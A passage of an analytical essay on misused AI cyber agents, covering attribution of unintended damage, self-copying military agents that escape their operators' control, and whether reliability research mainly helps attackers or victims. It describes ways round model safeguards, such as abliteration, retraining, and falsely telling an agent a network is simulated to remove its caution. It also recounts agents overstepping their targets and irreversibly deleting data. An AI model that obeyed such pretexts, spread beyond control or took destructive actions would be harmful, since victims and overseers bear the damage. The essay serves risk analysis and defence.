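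The excuse is more plausible for operators who never intended a break-in, such as OpenAI in the Hugging Face attack. A court would first have to decide whether anyone intended the access. *Morris* doesn't settle that question, because Morris meant his worm to enter other people's computers.

A state can claim that somebody else ran the agent, or admit running it but deny ordering the damage. International law gives little support to the second defense. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which courts often cite, attribute the acts of a state's organs to the state even if those organs exceed their authority or disobey instructions. The Commission had soldiers and officials in mind, not software, but it would be odd if a state had to answer for a colonel who disobeyed orders but not for a program the colonel launched that exceeded its instructions. Intent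 can still affect which rule the state has broken, since deliberately attacking a hospital is a different wrong from failing to take precautions.

The first denial works better, especially if the state uses contractors or criminals. Under the same articles, a state is responsible for a private group's conduct if the group acted on its instructions or under its direction or control, but outsiders can rarely prove this. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) urge governments not to give capable cyber agents to such proxies, even for deniability, because proxies may lack the discipline to keep the agents from spreading.

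American policy may make it harder to distinguish states from criminals. According to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, a presidential memorandum issued in summer 2026 sets up a programme for authorised private companies to carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups, under government supervision. If intelligence agencies can't clearly show that a group is connected to a foreign government, the programme's rule is to presume that it isn't. The memorandum does not exclude AI agents. An American company's agent could therefore damage a group that turns out to work for a foreign state, and that state would have to decide whether the US government had meant to attack it.

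### Reading damage that may be an accident

A state that suffers damage has to guess what the attacker intended, and unreliable agents make the guess harder. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival has ordered an attack on its hospitals, and an 80 per cent chance that the rival is only spying on them. A deliberate attack would cause an outage 90 per cent of the time. If spying agents accidentally cause an outage 5 per cent of the time, there is about an 82 per cent chance that an outage was deliberate. If they cause one 30 per cent of the time, the chance falls to about 43 per cent.

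The example is invented, but it shows that mistakes by agents can cause two kinds of misunderstanding. Governments that think accidents are rare will treat an accident as an attack. Once they think accidents are common, an attacker can hit a hospital on purpose and blame the software.

Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, by researchers behind the forecast of highly autonomous cyber agents, focuses on the initial mistake that could start a crisis. Decades of hacking between rival states have rarely led to serious escalation, partly because human operators could pause, redirect or abandon an operation. The researchers fear that an agent might spread beyond its target, or that a nuclear-armed state might think the agent was attacking the systems that control nuclear weapons. The crisis could then develop faster than anyone could explain what had happened. They consider this unlikely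 but potentially disastrous, and want states to promise not to use such agents against nuclear command systems.

What the attacker does next can help a victim judge whether the damage was intended. A state that made a mistake has reasons to hand over a decryption key, identify infected machines or explain how to stop the remaining copies, as Morris tried to do, while a state that wanted the damage would lose by helping. Saying that it was an accident proves little, because both kinds of state would say so.

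This test is weakest for irreversible damage, because nobody can return data that an agent has wiped. The attacker could still offer compensation or show its records. *AI-Cyber Operations* recommends tamper-proof logs of everything that government-approved agents do, so that supervisors can review incidents. Such logs might also help convince a foreign government, but they would reveal how the operation worked, and a suspicious victim might think they were forged.

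Victim states could instead ignore intent and respond to the harm. This would remove the reward for false excuses and give every operator a reason to be careful, but two governments could end up fighting over damage that neither wanted. A reasonable compromise is to demand repair and compensation for all damage, and to reserve the most dangerous responses for cases where there is evidence of intent other than the damage itself.

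### Military cyber agents

Dubber and Lazar, of the Australian National University, think that losing control of a Military AI Cyber Agent (MAICA) could be catastrophic. A MAICA would plan and carry out cyber operations entirely by itself. When they wrote in June 2025, there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed one.

Dubber and Lazar first argue that such agents are feasible. Security specialists often divide a cyberattack into seven stages, from studying the target to achieving the final aim. Dubber and Lazar found AI tools for each of the first six and describe the last, in which the attacker decides what to do with its access, as the weakest link. In their example, a state tells an agent to disrupt an election. The agent breaks into the electoral commission, learns from internal documents that officials print the voter rolls a week before polling day, and wipes the servers and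 backups eight days before the vote to leave the commission too little time to recover.

Second, Dubber and Lazar argue that states will probably build agents to attack one another's electricity, fuel and water supplies, since they already threaten these. Smaller powers without nuclear weapons might also want a "cyber dead hand", an agent that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys the government or cuts the country off. Dubber and Lazar expect rivalry to push states into using agents before testing them fully.

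The danger becomes catastrophic, in their view, because software can copy itself. A robot tank that goes out of control eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition. A MAICA could spread copies across the world, or divide one model between many machines and replace any part that defenders removed. Defenders could not be sure they had found every copy, and removing them all might require rebuilding large parts of the telephone and internet networks.

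This would meet the definition of loss of control in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, which is that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert what the system does. It would also make a MAICA a poor tool for coercion, because a state that can't remove its agents from a rival's power stations can't promise to remove them in return for a concession. A dead hand avoids part of this problem, because it is supposed to act only after the state has been attacked and has nothing left to bargain for. But it has to distinguish an attack from an ordinary failure. If a broken undersea cable cut the country off and the agent mistook this for an attack, it would retaliate against a rival that had done nothing.

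Dubber and Lazar answer three objections, one of which is that agents are too fragile to work without supervision, especially against an enemy who feeds them false information. They reply that computer networks are easier to interpret than battlefields, because every message follows a published format and carries labels. WannaCry and NotPetya together caused more than $14 billion of damage, although neither could adapt.

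That reply shows that an attack can be both crude and very destructive. It is less convincing about judgement, because an agent can't learn from the labels on network traffic what a machine is for or who depends on it. Anthropic's agents had no trouble with the formats when they broke into a real company with the same name as their fictional target. This kind of fragility may make a MAICA less useful to its operator but no safer for everyone else.

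Another objection is that a large model can't copy itself around the world without someone noticing the traffic. Dubber and Lazar point to several breaches in which thieves moved hundreds of gigabytes undetected, and suggest that an agent would put full copies only on powerful, neglected machines and small loading programs elsewhere. They admit that a model divided between distant computers would run slowly, but think this is an engineering problem that a well-funded state could solve within a few years. The comparison with WannaCry and NotPetya weakens their argument here, because each of those programs was only a few hundred kilobytes.

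The Chinese group's spying campaign and the joint attack on Hugging Face, both after June 2025, support some of the argument, but in each case the agents still depended on a company that could cut them off. If copies of the agents could survive on other people's machines, an expensive incident would become a catastrophe. This step in the argument has the least evidence, and Dubber and Lazar don't estimate how likely it is.

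Dubber and Lazar doubt that an international ban on MAICAs would hold, because cyber weapons are cheap and easy to deny, and a state can't show inspectors the software flaws it relies on without making them useless. Criminals and the most reckless governments would ignore a ban anyway. Dubber and Lazar prefer to limit the spread of the technology, develop ways to disable agents, and keep manual controls and paper records for essential services. Manual controls and paper records work whether or not the attacker intended the damage or can stop it.

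## Whether this is a reason to make agents more reliable

Manual controls and paper records limit the damage after an agent goes wrong. Developers could also make such damage rarer by making agents more reliable, so that they do what their operators want more consistently and fail less often and less severely. But criminals and states would then have more reliable agents too.

The argument for making agents more reliable anyway starts with developers' inability to prevent all misuse. According to Dotterrer and colleagues, AISI eventually got past the safeguards of every model it tested, and an attacker who downloads a model can retrain it in private. Most extortionists want the data to be recoverable and most spies want the victim's systems to keep running, so an agent that did exactly what they wanted would cause less irreversible harm than one that blundered. Research that reduces blunders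 would therefore help victims even if it didn't prevent any attacks.

The argument against making agents more reliable is that an agent that makes fewer mistakes is a better weapon. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung similarly argue that misuse requires alignment. Dotterrer and colleagues count inconsistency among the main obstacles to autonomous attacks. An attacker often gets only one try at a stage of an intrusion, since a failed attempt can alert the people watching the network. If an agent gets each stage of a ten-stage intrusion right 90 per cent of the time, it completes the intrusion about 35 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per stage, it completes the intrusion about 60 per cent of the time, so a modest gain in consistency would produce about 70 per cent more successful break-ins.

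An agent's failure protects the victim only if it happens before the damage. When JADEPUFFER's agent couldn't find ENCFORGE on the server in July, it apparently encrypted nothing. In June, it made its mistakes after taking full control of the database, and they left the victim worse off. Much of the disagreement about reliability research is over which of these kinds of failure the research would prevent.

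### The trade-off in numbers

The expected harm from misused agents is

*N* × (*i* × *I* + *u* × *U*)

where *N* is the number of attacks, *i* is the chance that an attack does the harm its operator intended, and *I* is the size of that harm. The chance and size of unintended damage are *u* and *U*.

Suppose there are 100 attacks, each with a 0.3 chance of doing intended harm of size 1 and a 0.2 chance of doing unintended damage of size 3. The unintended damage is larger because data that nobody can recover is worse than data held for ransom. The expected harm is 100 × (0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 3), or 90. Now suppose more reliable agents raise the chance of intended harm to 0.6 and cut the chance of unintended damage to 0.05. The expected harm per attack falls from 0.9 to 0.6 × 1 + 0.05 × 3, or 0.75. The total falls to 75 if there are still 100 attacks, but it exceeds 90 if there are more than 120.

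An improvement might also affect only one of the two chances:

| Agents | Chance of intended harm | Chance of unintended damage | Harm per attack | Attacks at which total harm reaches 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 100 |
| Better at both | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 120 |
| Only more careful | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 200 |
| Only more effective | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 75 |

All these numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If unintended damage were less than twice as large as intended harm, agents that were better at both causing the intended harm and avoiding unintended damage would do more harm overall, even if the number of attacks didn't increase.

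More reliable agents would probably lead to more attacks, because they make attacking more profitable. If an attempt costs $60, doubling the success rate from 0.3 to 0.6 cuts the average cost of a successful attack from $200 to $100. Victims would also pay more to attackers who could reliably return their data. A 20 per cent rise in attacks would not be unusual, since attackers claimed 50 per cent more victims in 2025 alone. But the number of attacks also depends on things that better agents don't change, such as how easily criminals can launder money.

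To replace the invented numbers, researchers would have to measure all five quantities for misused agents, before and after an improvement. Gangs' websites give a rough count of victims, but attacks that fail early mostly go unreported, which makes *i* hard to estimate. Testers could estimate *u* by running misused agents against dummy companies. The number of extra attacks an improvement caused would be the hardest to measure, because the police, the victims and the price of stolen passwords all change at the same time.

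Operators might also supervise a more reliable agent less, which could increase the unintended damage. Suppose an agent makes a destructive mistake in 10 per cent of attacks and its operator catches half of those mistakes, so 5 per cent of attacks do unintended damage. If a better agent errs in only 6 per cent of attacks but the operator stops checking, 6 per cent do unintended damage. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mention a similar danger, that alignment techniques which work well but not well enough could make people careless.

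The formula also leaves out agents used lawfully, which are the majority and can also delete a company's records by mistake. If better agents raised the number of attacks to 140, the harm from misuse would rise from 90 to 105. Preventing five accidents in lawful use, each causing 3 units of harm, would offset that increase.

### How researchers measure reliability

The most detailed attempt to measure reliability comes from a group at Princeton University. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, complain that most tests report only how often an agent succeeds. That figure can't distinguish an agent that always fails at the same tasks from one that fails at random, or a badly formatted answer from a deleted file. Borrowing from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, they divide reliability into four parts and measure them in twelve ways:

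- **Consistency** is whether the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task.
- **Robustness** is whether it still works when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user words the request differently.
- **Predictability** is whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right.
- **Safety** is how often it breaks a rule, such as a ban on destructive operations, and how much harm results.

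They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 research questions and 26 customer service requests for an airline, five times each. If an agent succeeds in a fraction *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds three times out of five scores 0.04. One that succeeds every time scores 1, and so does one that fails every time, because the score measures only whether the result is repeatable.

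Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose much more. The components of reliability changed unevenly. Consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents coped well with the tool failures that the researchers introduced, but many did worse when given reworded instructions. The newest models broke far fewer of the airline's rules. Most of the remaining violations were of low or moderate severity, and the most common were wrong charges and refunds.

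The safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and the average severity of violations. That product has the same form as *u* × *U*, but an agent can score well despite rare disasters. An agent scores 0.95 if it does harm of severity 0.25 in 20 per cent of tasks, or if 5 per cent of its tasks result in harm of the maximum severity, 1. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall average for a similar reason, since good scores on other measures could mask the danger of an agent that is safe 99 per cent of the time and catastrophic the rest.

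These results are only a rough guide to misuse. The tasks were lawful, another language model judged the violations, and the researchers did not test deliberate attacks on the agent, which defenders are likely to use against an intruder's agent. Still, if the airline results carry over to misuse, agents have improved most in ways that victims of an attack would want and least in the consistency that attackers need, although rising accuracy would also have helped attackers.

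### Whom each part of reliability helps

Attackers benefit most from consistency, because it lets them complete long intrusions and learn from a rehearsal what the agent will do later. Victims would benefit a little too. A gang that rehearsed with a consistent agent could discover before the real attack that the agent loses the decryption key. If the gang missed the fault, researchers who found it at one victim could warn the others, as Halcyon did with Sicarii.

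Robustness helps whoever benefits from the behaviour it preserves. It can help an intruder by letting an agent recover from failed logins, or protect hospitals by making a model keep refusing to attack them, however cleverly someone words the request. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see robustness as one kind of safety research that may not make misuse easier, because it makes existing behaviour more stable without giving a user finer control over it.

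Accurate reporting mainly helps operators, such as the Chinese spying group that had to check Claude's results. But a warning that no backup exists could also save the victim's database if it comes before the deletion. Rabanser and colleagues waited until agents had finished to ask how confident they were, which is too late to prevent such a mistake. They also found that some recent models had become worse at telling which of their research answers were right, even though their average confidence had moved closer to their average success rate.

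Staying within scope protects bystanders more than the chosen victim. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document describing how the company's models should behave, says that an agent and its user should agree on what the agent may do, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop and ask. An agent that followed these rules for a ransomware gang would still attack the gang's chosen company, but it would leave that company's suppliers alone. Discussing scope could also help the victim, because an operator who had never thought about the decryption key would probably tell the agent to keep it if the agent asked.

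An agent that stops when told helps an operator who has hit the wrong target, and makes the operator's promise to call off an attack more believable. The Model Spec also requires a shutdown timer, after which the agent does nothing until someone approves a new scope. The timer works even if the victim has disconnected its network and no order can get through. But stopping can also do damage if the agent has deleted the originals and not yet saved the key, so OpenAI wants agents to plan for a sudden shutdown before they take an irreversible step.

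Building systems that accept correction also carries a risk. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that anyone who can correct a system can also repurpose it, so an obedient agent would obey a thief who took it over. Attackers, meanwhile, worry that a defender might forge the order to stop.

Victims have the most to gain from caution before irreversible actions. OpenAI suggests that agents back up data first, try the step in a dry run, and record what they did and how to reverse it. In one of its examples, a user asks an assistant to delete old promotional emails, and the assistant offers to archive them instead. If the agent in the June attack had worked this way, it would have tried decrypting a record before deleting the originals and copied the databases before wiping them.

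The copy would probably have gone to the attacker's server, though, and the operator could then have threatened to publish it. For a victim with no backups, that is still better than losing the data, but it is worse for one who has backups and needs to keep the contents secret.

Refusing harmful tasks helps only the victims of an attack, and a criminal would consider a refusal a reliability failure. Developers can make refusals harder to bypass. Dotterrer and colleagues cite AISI's finding that the expert effort needed to bypass leading models' safeguards on biological weapons rose 40-fold within six months. Better refusals reduce both the number of attacks and their chance of success, so they don't involve the trade-off described above.

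### Whether caution would survive misuse

Developers train caution and refusals into the same model, and an attacker who removes the refusals might lose the caution too. That probably depends on the attacker's method.

Lying to a model doesn't change the model itself, and a pretext of security testing might even make it more careful, but the effect depends on the details of the lie. OpenAI tells its models to act as if side effects are real, even when they seem to be in a simulation, unless someone explicitly instructs them otherwise. An attacker who told such a model that the network was a simulation could therefore stop it from being cautious. Claiming to be testing a live system would keep the model cautious, which would suit an extortionist who hopes to sell the data back.

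Retraining is riskier for the attacker. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite studies in which tiny amounts of extra training overwrote the behaviour that developers had instilled. Attackers can also use abliteration, which edits a downloaded model's internals to remove its refusals. Caution might survive either treatment if the model learned it as part of doing technical work well, as a good engineer learns to make a backup before changing a database. If the same internal mechanism makes the model hesitate over a deletion and refuse to write malware, removing the refusals would also remove the caution. No published study seems to have tested this, although it would be fairly simple to compare a model's caution before and after removing its refusals.

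Saboteurs aside, attackers would not want to remove all caution anyway. They are more likely to turn off requests for permission, which cost time.

The Model Spec places its rules on scope and side effects at the highest level of authority, so users and business customers aren't supposed to be able to override them. But an agent minimises side effects within the task it has accepted. If the operator orders it to delete a database, the deletion doesn't count as a side effect because it is the task. At best, then, caution prevents damage that the operator didn't ask for. That includes damage from gaps in the instructions, such as not saying whether to keep a key, since OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes agents as filling in missing details themselves while controlling side effects.

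OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow these rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well they do. A good score would describe the model that OpenAI sells, but an attacker may be running something different. Part of an agent's good behaviour also comes from the software around the model, as OpenAI found after the Hugging Face attack, and attackers who build their own scaffold would not have that software.

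### Whether the research changes what attackers can do

Companies would be making agents more reliable even if nobody worried about misuse. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. Customers won't hand important work to an agent that might delete it, so developers have a strong commercial reason to fix the problem.

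Research motivated by safety may therefore only bring some improvements forward. If the example's figures are for one year, better agents prevent 15 units of harm a year when the number of attacks stays at 100, and research that makes them available six months sooner prevents 7.5 units in total. The argument against making agents more reliable is weaker for the same reason. If the number of attacks rose to 140, better agents would add 15 units of harm a year, and having them six months sooner would add 7.5.

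Attackers can also fix some faults with ordinary software, as JADEPUFFER's operator seems to have done for lost keys with ENCFORGE. Lost keys best illustrate the case for reliability research, but they are among the problems for which attackers need that research least. Better judgement might stop an agent from deleting the wrong database or entering a hospital's network by mistake, which an encryption program can't do.

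Unreliability is a weak safeguard because it deters careful users more than careless ones. Rabanser and colleagues say that an agent that succeeds at 90 per cent of tasks but fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone. A criminal might still let it work alone, since most of its failures hurt the victims instead, and the criminal can move on to another company if an attack fails.

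Unreliability also puts off defenders. Dotterrer and colleagues observe that an attacking agent can be useful for a single narrow task, while a defending agent has to work continuously across a complicated network, where one wrong action could disrupt the systems it protects or open a gap for an intruder. The comparison isn't exact, because many of the defensive agents they reviewed were trained by trial and error in simulated networks and don't use language models. But if it holds, defenders gain more than attackers from the same improvement in reliability. The value of *i* in the formula could then fall, because better-defended victims would be harder to attack.

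Misuse is therefore a fairly weak reason to fund reliability research in general, most of which customers will pay for anyway. It is a better reason to fund research on making agents cautious in ways that protect outsiders and persist after someone removes the model's refusals. The victims of a criminal's agent aren't the developer's customers, so the market gives developers little reason to build in this caution. Armed forces may be an exception. Dotterrer and colleagues expect military operators to need models without the usual refusals, and suggest that developers supply them with special versions. A government buying such a model would presumably still want it to stop on command and leave civilian networks alone.

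### Backups, patches and monitoring

Other measures reduce harm whether or not agents become more reliable. For example, backups that an attacker can't reach reduce both intended and unintended damage. If they halved both in the example, the expected harm would fall from 90 to 45 with today's agents. With more reliable agents, it would stay below 90 as long as there were fewer than 240 attacks. Backups also make the attacker's competence matter much less, unless the threat is to publish the data.

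Installing the fixes that software makers release, known as patching, keeps some attackers out altogether and would have closed the flaw that let JADEPUFFER's agent in. Verizon reported in 2024 that organisations took 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were already using, while attackers took an average of five days to start using a newly disclosed flaw. Part of the delay is hard to avoid because a hospital, for example, can't simply switch off its medical systems to install an update.

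AI can speed up the earlier stages. In a 2025 contest held by DARPA, a US military research agency, autonomous systems found 86 per cent of the flaws the organisers planted and repaired 68 per cent, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Somebody still has to test each repair and install it without breaking anything. An administrator will leave that to an agent only if the agent is reliable, so this is another way reliability research could help potential victims.

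Companies that run models for their customers can watch for misuse and ban the accounts responsible, as Anthropic has done. They could also verify customers' identities. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that such checks, along with outside risk assessments and clearer liability for AI harms, can reduce misuse without making misalignment worse. Monitoring does not cover attackers who run a downloaded model on their own machines. Attackers who use stolen accounts can switch to another when one is banned.

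Providers might be able to repair some of the damage. If an agent prints a decryption key but doesn't save it, the key may still pass through the provider's systems, and a provider that had kept the transcript could give the key to the victim. The victim or the police would have to find out which company's model the attacker had used, and ask before the company deleted its records.
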